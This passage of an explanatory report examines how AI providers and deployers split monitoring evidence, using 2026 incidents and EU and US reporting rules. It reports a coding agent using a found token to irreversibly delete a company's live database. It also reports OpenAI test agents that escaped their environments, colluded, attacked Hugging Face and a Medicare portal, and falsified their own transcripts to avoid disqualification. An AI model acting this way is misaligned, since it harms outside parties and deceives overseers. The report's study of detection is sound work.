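| Model's earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
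| Instruction to write shorter texts | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

(The days run to the first fix, and the fix for the wrong servers took up to two weeks longer to reach every platform.)

Anthropic made the first change of 2026 deliberately, to shorten waiting times. It explained the new setting inside the product and reversed it when users said they preferred better answers.

The second was a bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save money. Instead it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made earlier changes. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

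The third change told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation showed a 3% drop in quality.

Anthropic had promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Such evaluations might not have caught these faults, which were in the product's code and instructions rather than the servers that run the model. The faults did not affect retailers that called the API directly, but they might have affected a retailer that had built its agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK.

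Although Anthropic held the whole record, it did not identify the faults before users reported problems, and it credits their specific, reproducible reports with letting it find them. By then some users had lost patience. Fortune (2026) reported that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. A provider can't treat every surge of complaints as proof of a fault, because people also complain about models that haven't changed. Dated scores from a deployer that ran the same test every day would be easier to use than general complaints, because Anthropic could compare them with its list of recent changes.

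### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, another company's product, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the loss the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded with its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

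According to Abdelwahab, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem. It found a Railway access token, a kind of password for software, stored on the user's machine. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume. Railway's API carried out the command immediately, as it would have for any script with a valid token. PocketOS could no longer see the backups either.

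Four companies each had part of the evidence:

| Company | What it probably had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, or a cloud host | The text of the command, as the model wrote it | The contents of the volume |
| Cursor | The command, before its software ran it | The contents of the volume |
| Railway | A request with a valid token | The task the user had given the agent |
| PocketOS | The task, and soon afterwards an empty database | Any warning |

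The model's traffic identified the volume only by its id, a string of letters and digits. A monitor that read the command could have detected the deletion, but not that a business depended on the data.

PocketOS noticed the deletion first. Crane says he told Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion took far less time than that, and nobody stopped the agent before it finished. A monitor running alongside the conversation, like OpenAI's monitor for agents, would probably also have been too late, because a single command did all the damage.

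Crane wrote that after more than 30 hours he still didn't know whether he would get the deleted data back. Railway keeps additional backups in another location in case of disaster, and it later restored everything.

Railway acknowledges its own part in the incident. Anyone who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay. The token also gave access to the entire account. Railway offered narrower tokens but admits that its website didn't make clear which one to choose. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

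Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong, because a delay on deleting volumes would not stop an agent that logged in to the database and erased its contents row by row.

The explanations of the agent's behaviour are weaker evidence than the facts about the API. Abdelwahab writes that the agent judged the deletion a reasonable step, but Railway's servers received only the command, so he presumably relied on what Crane had published. The model produced the "confession" in Crane's title after the deletion, and it may not match the reasoning that led the agent to delete the data. Cursor and Anthropic had better records of the session, but neither seems to have published an account.

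### Whether sharing records would have helped

In each case, different parties could have acted sooner, and they would have needed different things:

| Case | Who could have acted sooner | What they would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | FoloToy | A few test conversations |
| Spying campaign | Anthropic | Comparison of requests over time; reports from the targets |
| Degraded answers | Anthropic | Dated test results from many deployers |
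| Deleted database | Railway or Cursor | A delay or an approval step before deletions |

The degraded answers are the only case in which closer cooperation between provider and deployer would clearly have helped. FoloToy didn't need OpenAI's records to find out what its own bear would talk about. In the spying campaign, an alert to the deployer would have warned the attackers. PocketOS's data depended on a fourth company that neither trained the model nor built the agent.

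The $240 refund most resembles the database deletion. In both cases, the agent had permission to act and issued a valid command, but applied it to the wrong object. The retailer could copy Railway's remedy by holding each refund for an hour, leaving time to check it against the delivery records before paying.

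## Case reports of agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In most of the commercial failures, the evidence was spread across several companies. But when AI developers run agents themselves to train and test their models, one company is both provider and deployer. It has the prompts, the full reasoning and the tool calls, and it can stop the run. In 2026, several such agents entered the systems of outside organisations. The dates of these incidents show how long a developer can take to notice the intrusion, even when it has nearly all of the agent's own records.

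To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had turned off safeguards in these runs that it applies to customers' traffic. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The cases therefore can't show how often an agent in an ordinary third-party product, such as one used by a shop or a bank, would do the same.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

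In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

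OpenAI published its own technical report in August, with a timeline. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in and a fourth after it:

| Date | Warning | Response |
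|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | A monitoring alert followed the failure of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked credentials; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
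| July 19 | The security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI stopped the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June warning is the most telling because the responders correctly identified which test the activity came from and knew that its agents were using an internal server to exchange messages. They had this evidence two weeks before the break-in and judged that it didn't justify stopping the test.

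On-call staff at OpenAI had seen the agents communicating, but when the company dealt with the July 5 alert eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that this was happening or why it mattered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the test. OpenAI held all of these records, but each of its teams knew only part of what had happened, much as a provider and a deployer do.

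Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's report is the main source for what staff knew at each stage, since METR's investigation did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's response.

The security tool raised the fourth alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

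### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face noticed the attack well before OpenAI did, without access to any prompts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, states that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a date between July 13 and 15. The company's software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in.

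According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems. The agents kept trying new routes, and their thousands of failures hid the attempts that worked. A monitor that rated each event separately could easily have dismissed them all.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to use the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the agent had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions recovered from those logs, between July 9 and July 13. The sandbox was probably the customer's environment at the cloud company Modal that OpenAI describes as a launchpad for the attack. If so, some of the best evidence was on machines that belonged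 to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI.

The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' abuse monitoring systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. A classifier that receives only the text can't easily distinguish a victim studying an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

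On July 16, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. While investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking the victim to cancel credentials it had already cancelled. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part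 in the attack on July 21.

### What the agents' reasoning added

OpenAI later gave outside investigators the kind of record that deployers never get. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files.

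Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that the attack was meant to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes models that tried to find solutions online. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

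METR's explanation draws on more direct evidence but also has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read much of them, and the data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

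Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out without knowing any of this.

The agents' belief about the scorer also led some of them to try to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small successful falsifications, in which the record showed a different command from the one that ran, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent with enough control over its surroundings can therefore corrupt the evidence in its own traces. The retailer can check for this against its payment system, which keeps a separate record of each refund, but only if the agent can't write to those records.

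### The Medicare portal

The second incident began earlier but took much longer to come to light. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time (June 18 in San Francisco), an internal OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

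Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which an Australian minister released on November 23:

1. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review of past training and test runs.
2. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address for security tips from the public.
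3. On September 11, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email during a daily check of that inbox.
4. On September 15, they confirmed that the portal was vulnerable and took it offline.
5. On September 19, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.

In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia searched its own logs only after receiving the email, to check that the agent had done nothing more.

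Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said its review had identified activity involving several Australian government websites and services, so delays may be worth measuring for services other than the Medicare portal.

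The choice of inbox added little to the earlier delays, but it recalls the uncertainty at NIST's workshops about where to report a model's bad behaviour. OpenAI treated the matter as a software vulnerability. The agency did too at first, and rated its impact as low. The AI Safety Institute became involved late. When a minister's adviser asked on September 19 whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's security chief said no.

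OpenAI could find the intrusion after nearly two months only because it still had the records. If a customer's agent had done the same thing on June 19 without triggering a flag, OpenAI might have had no text to review by August, because it usually keeps API logs for no more than 30 days.

### Detection lags

The table counts from the first known access to confidential data in each case:

| Incident | Who found out | When | Time since first access |
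|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | About July 13–15 | 2–4 days |
| | OpenAI received an alert about its own systems | July 19 | 8 days |
| | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | July 20 | 9 days |
| Medicare portal, June 19 | OpenAI found the intrusion in old records | By August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| | Services Australia read OpenAI's email | September 11 | 84 days |

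OpenAI's alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It helped OpenAI protect its own systems but was too late to protect Hugging Face's.

In the Medicare case, at least 29 of the 84 days passed between OpenAI finding the intrusion and emailing the agency. Faster monitoring would not have shortened that delay. The portal stayed online with the same weakness throughout, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

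Two incidents are too few for a meaningful average, and a table compiled in July would have left out the Medicare intrusion because nobody had discovered it yet.

### Tests by other developers and contractors

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI's, left their test environments and entered real companies' systems. The contractor Irregular ran some of these tests.

When a contractor sets up the test environment, the records are split further. The contractor would normally have the network and machine logs, while the developer would have the prompts and outputs if the model ran on its servers. The developer may struggle to tell from the prompts whether a target is real, because text describing an attack on an invented company looks much like text describing an attack on a real one. The difference may be clear only from the network logs, so the contractor would have to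 watch them during the test and tell the developer quickly if the model reached a real address.

### How much applies to ordinary products

The main lesson for deployers is that having access to a model's records doesn't ensure that they will discover problems promptly. OpenAI had every agent's reasoning, but before July it had monitored reasoning mainly in internal coding work, not research runs. A retailer that stores complete traces but rarely reads them would be in a similar position.

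Hugging Face also had evidence that the developer lacked, and used it sooner. A deployer could benefit from such outside evidence by making itself easy to reach. If the refund agent started sending strange requests to the courier's computers, the courier might be the first to notice, and it would need to know whom to call at the retailer, even outside business hours.

Tracing an agent back to its model would probably take a victim more steps if the agent were part of a commercial product. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server because OpenAI was running the agents itself. If one of OpenAI's customers had been running them, Hugging Face might have found the name of the customer's server or a cloud host's instead. It would then have needed that company to identify the model provider and pass on the relevant request IDs.

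Customers' agents run with more safeguards than the ones in these tests. OpenAI says a second model that reviews risky actions in Codex, its coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. In another experiment, Codex's usual software and instructions cut the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate for the reviewer. A retailer that builds its own agent on the API gets Codex's instructions and reviewer only if it uses Codex.

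### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. Its new rules also set out what happens after a warning:

1. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces worrying activity.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run.
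3. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Under the third rule, on-call staff would need a firm reason to let such a run continue. On June 27, they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt all tests of a certain kind across the company, and it plans to specify who decides whether to pause and whether to notify outsiders.

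OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents had been discussing how to cheat since July 8. But the company developed the system already knowing about the incident, and catching a known attack in old records is easier than catching an unfamiliar one among many harmless runs.

On July 11, an agent shared working credentials with the other agents only 26 minutes after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's confidential data. If the first alarm had come with the break-in itself, staff who took the full half hour to assess it would have been too late to stop the credentials from being shared.

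Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a severe signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that a slow response over the weekend of July 11 and 12 may have given the agents extra time.

The Australian documents describe repairs to the portal's code but no new system to detect such intrusions. They also show that a victim may want to delay publication of a breach. A ministerial adviser had read in the press that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days, and on September 18 the adviser worried that the company might announce this one. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent.

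## Laws and proposals on sharing what each side sees

What providers and deployers tell each other still depends mostly on contracts and goodwill. Lawmakers in the EU and some US states now require companies to monitor AI, keep logs or report accidents, but mainly for sensitive uses and disasters. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed ways for the two sides to share more information.

### What "provider" and "deployer" mean in EU law

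The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, whoever built it.

The retailer is therefore a provider under the EU's definition because it built the refund agent, even though another company trained the model. The Austrian regulator RTR confirms that integrating someone else's model makes a company a "downstream provider". The retailer is also a deployer because it runs the agent on its own website. If it had bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would be the provider and the retailer only a deployer.

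The text below uses "system provider" and "system user" in place of the Act's two terms. "Model provider" still means the company that trained the model, and the Act has separate rules for model providers.

The retailer is both the system's provider and its user, which weakens some of the Act's rules on sharing information. Where a system user must report a problem to the system provider, the retailer's support staff would in effect be reporting to its own engineers, and the model provider would not receive the report.

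### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. According to the National Law Review, one group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

The rules for the first group were due to start in August 2026, and those for the second a year later. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on July 24, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Six articles matter most for monitoring:

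| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
| 25 | System provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give |
| 26 | System user | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report risks and serious incidents |
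| 72 | System provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |
| 73 | System provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority |

Article 12 mostly leaves open what the logs must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logged events must be relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the provider and the user. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd.

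An OpenTelemetry trace with text capture off is an automatic log, but Zhu and Pu's experiment suggests it may not contain enough information to find where a fault began.

The phrase "under their control" also limits what companies must keep. The retailer controls its own traces but not the copies of its prompts on the model provider's servers or the hidden reasoning that only the model provider can read. The six-month rule for system providers and users wouldn't stop OpenAI from deleting its abuse logs after 30 days.

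Companies can struggle to produce even the logs they control when an authority asks for them. Most mid-sized companies have retention policies, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But they often lack proof that those policies cover a particular AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

Some vendors offer to supply the proof. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's software in *Traccia*. The software adds a hash to each OpenTelemetry record and maps the records to the Act's logging articles. If anyone alters the data, the hash no longer matches, so it can show that nobody edited a record later, but not that the record was complete or true. For example, if the retailer never logged the order number, the hash would not reveal the omission.

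### Who tells whom about a serious incident

Suppose a bank discovers that the AI system it bought to assess loan applications has been unlawfully rejecting people from one ethnic group. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to immediately inform first the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The bank must also stop using the system if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk.

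The system provider must then report to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, which run from the day the system provider or, where applicable, the system user becomes aware of the incident:

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries | 2 days |
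| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A first report can be incomplete. The system provider must investigate afterwards, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could destroy evidence of the cause.

If the bank can't reach the system provider, the bank must report the incident itself. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025, and the Commission released the draft eight weeks later (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

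This chain doesn't include the model provider. If the loan system runs on a GPT model, OpenAI may learn of the incident only if the system provider asks it for help or is required by their contract to report it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the EU AI Act requires a system provider and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The two companies settle the details themselves, and a small system provider has little power to negotiate with a large model provider. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may publish model contract terms to help, but companies don't have to use them.

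Under the same article, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by making a general chatbot screen job applicants, becomes the system provider. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. However, the original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and one sentence in its terms of use could be enough.

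The duties in Articles 72 and 73 have been in force since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whom the duties can bind before then. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on monitoring plans that the Commission must still publish, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the AI Office is developing guidelines on how companies along the supply chain divide their responsibilities.

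### What model providers must disclose in the EU

Model providers have had their own duties since August 2025. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the list of what those companies receive, which starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules and release date.

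This information describes the model in general, so the retailer could learn from it what the model is suitable for, but not whether the provider had flagged one of the retailer's conversations.

Since July 31, 2026, a company in the retailer's position has also been able to complain if it believes that a model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The Commission describes the channel for this in *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The channel could help a retailer that never received the documentation, but it gives no right to an explanation of why the model picked the coffee machine.

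Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. The article requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. They match those in Article 73, except that the code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

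Companies that sign the code also promise to look for incidents outside their own traffic, such as in news coverage and research papers, and to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents to them. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a channel from the retailer to the model provider. It covers only serious incidents, and the resulting reports go to the authorities, not to other companies that use the model.

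### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, binds companies that train "frontier" models, meaning those that need more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A retailer that rents a model has no duties under it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
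- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve particular conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon.

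The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a deployer or a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline. Large frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Illinois has addressed frontier AI in SB 315.

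### The refund agent under these rules

A refund agent isn't in any of the high-risk fields that the National Law Review lists. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. They gave the retailer one new duty, to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't help anyone find a wrong refund.

| Fault | Who must report it |
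|---|---|
| The agent refunds $240 instead of $35 | Nobody |
| An employee gives the agent a faulty instruction | Nobody |
| A customer lies to get a refund | Nobody |
| One person gets twenty shops' chatbots to write phishing emails | Nobody, unless the emails lead to very serious harm |
| A model update causes wrong refunds at a thousand retailers | Probably nobody |
| The agent shows a customer someone else's orders | The retailer, under data protection law, if this puts that person at risk |

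The model update shows how high the thresholds are. At $205 each, the thousand additional wrong refunds a day would cost the retailers $205,000 a day, and the losses would take more than 13 years to reach California's $1 billion. Even then, the law would probably not apply, since it doesn't cover conduct like a careless refund. The EU sets no figure for "serious harm to property", so a model provider might have to consider reporting much sooner under Article 55, if it knew about the losses at all. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 legal analysis, notes that this threshold is difficult to apply uniformly.

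The last row differs because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies. The retailer has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR requires a company that processes data on the retailer's behalf, as model providers often do, to tell the retailer directly about a breach without undue delay.

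The Commission has proposed to relax this. Under the plan, as Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes it, companies would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. They would file cybersecurity and data protection reports through a single entry point, which would spare them from submitting the same facts several times. But they might no longer have to report that a customer saw a stranger's order for a kettle.

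A small change could bring the agent under the strict rules. If the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably count as a credit assessment system. From December 2027, the retailer would then need automatic logs, a monitoring plan and a written agreement with its model provider.

### Deadlines start only when someone notices

All of these deadlines run from the time a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so they can shorten the delay between discovery and warning but not the time before discovery. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after finding the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal before it told the agency. Had a 15-day limit applied, it would have cut that wait roughly in half, but it would not have affected the weeks before OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records.

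A deadline of this kind can discourage monitoring, since a company that doesn't look for problems has none to report. The AI Act counters this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to actively collect data, but it has no similar requirement for a refund agent.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the research prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside the EU's rules. Under California's law, the most relevant category would be deception of the developer, because METR found agents that had falsified their own transcripts. Lawyers could dispute whether those small falsifications showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

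### Identifiers for agents

Most proposals for sharing more information would not require a disaster to happen first. For example, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one run of the retailer's agent. Each identifier would be linked to information about the system and who is responsible for it.

If the retailer's agent contacted the courier to ask about the kettle, it would attach its identifier to the request. If the agent then sent thousands of strange requests, the courier could use the identifier to find the retailer's emergency contact. The retailer could look up the run in its traces and, if necessary, give the model provider the response IDs.

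This could close a gap in trace context. A `traceparent` value helps only those with access to the spans, but the courier needs to know whom to call. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

An attacker could leave the identifier off or copy someone else's. Digital signatures can make copying difficult, and the courier could refuse requests from agents without an identifier or limit what those agents can do. Such restrictions give honest companies a reason to use identifiers, and Chan and colleagues expect some of the demand to come from the businesses that agents deal with.

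But the reply depends on websites being able to recognise an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and outside machines, and software that passes for an ordinary user doesn't need an agent's identifier. Strict checks could also exclude small developers who can't easily register, or people with good reasons for staying anonymous. An identifier would add nothing in the case of the $240 refund, since the retailer already knows whose agent it was.

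### Linking requests without revealing who sent them

Anthropic's researchers couldn't reliably join API requests into sessions, and they have called for industry-wide work on ways to do this while protecting privacy. For one retailer, the simplest solution is to send a random session code with every model call, in place of the conversation id its software already uses for its own traces. The provider could then see that the customer's question about the $240 belongs to the same conversation as the refund, without learning who she is.

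The provider already receives the text and in simple cases can match requests by their repeated content, so a session code mostly helps with the difficult cases. Deployers may still object that the code gives the provider a fuller picture of their business, including how long conversations last and where customers give up. The provider could delete the code together with the text. The code is easy to add, but it would not help against someone who spreads abuse over many shops, because each shop would produce its own codes.

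Linking a person's requests across shops requires a shared code. A system could work like this:

1. A neutral organisation holds a secret key.
2. When a shopper logs in, the shop asks the organisation to turn her email address into a code. Cryptographic methods allow it to do this without learning the address.
3. Every shop gets the same code for the same address and sends it with its model calls.
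4. The provider sees that several suspicious requests have the same code and investigates.

Unlike with a plain hash, someone with a list of email addresses couldn't work out the codes alone, because they would need the key.

In the example of the twenty phishing emails, eight reach the model provider directly, seven go through a cloud host, and neither company notices a pattern. With a shared code, each company could investigate after three alerts about the same person, and both would probably get that many. The five shops that run open-weight models would still see only one odd conversation each.

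Privacy is a much more serious problem here than with session codes. A code that follows a shopper from store to store would be useful to advertisers, and the provider could use it to build a profile of her. The organisation could change the key every week so that old and new codes don't match. The provider would then still catch somebody who contacts twenty shops in an afternoon, but not somebody who takes twenty weeks. It would miss somebody with twenty email addresses even if the key never changed. Because opening another account is so easy, the benefit may not justify the tracking, at least for misuse no worse than phishing.

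### The case for duties on third-party products

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, argues that model providers should impose stricter conditions on their customers. Its *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) compares providers' own products, such as ChatGPT, with products that other companies build using an API, and says that safety seemed to be optional in practice for the second group. Six months after first recommending changes, the think tank reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none of these companies had adopted the changes.

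It gives priority to four measures:

- End users can report a problem to both the deployer and the model provider.
- Content filters and similar tools are on by default, and providers require deployers to use them.
- Providers publish regular figures on violations and on their actions against deployers and end users, with deployers' own reports included.
- Providers give deployers clear documentation on how to follow the rules.

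The argument for the first measure is that a deployer that has broken the provider's rules, knowingly or not, has no reason to pass on complaints that reveal it. The think tank's example is My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app that ran on OpenAI's technology. A person who got a harmful answer from ChatGPT could report it directly to OpenAI, but a report in My AI went only to Snapchat. OpenAI and Microsoft had public forms, but users had to find them on the companies' websites, and neither company required deployers to forward complaints.

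A direct channel from users to the model provider might have helped with the teddy bear. A parent who heard the bear explain where to find knives could have told OpenAI as well as FoloToy, although OpenAI could have done nothing about the answers from Mistral's model. The channel would help less with refunds, because the customer who was refunded too much has little reason to complain, and OpenAI couldn't check her story if she did.

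Providers could object that they would receive too many such complaints to handle. If a thousand retailers each handle 1,000 conversations a day, and one conversation in 1,000 leads to a report, the provider receives 1,000 reports a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 50 hours, much of it spent on complaints about late parcels. A form that asks users what kind of problem they had could send complaints about parcels to the retailer alone and complaints about dangerous advice to both companies.

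Reporting also raises a privacy objection, because a report isn't much use without the conversation. The user could choose to attach the conversation, or the deployer could send only the response ID, which the provider could use to find the text if it still has it, though under zero data retention it usually won't.

Since 2024, some providers have begun to exchange more information with deployers, such as by letting them send end-user identifiers and by notifying them about individual users. These measures mostly help providers act on what they detect themselves, and don't give a shopper a way to reach the model provider.

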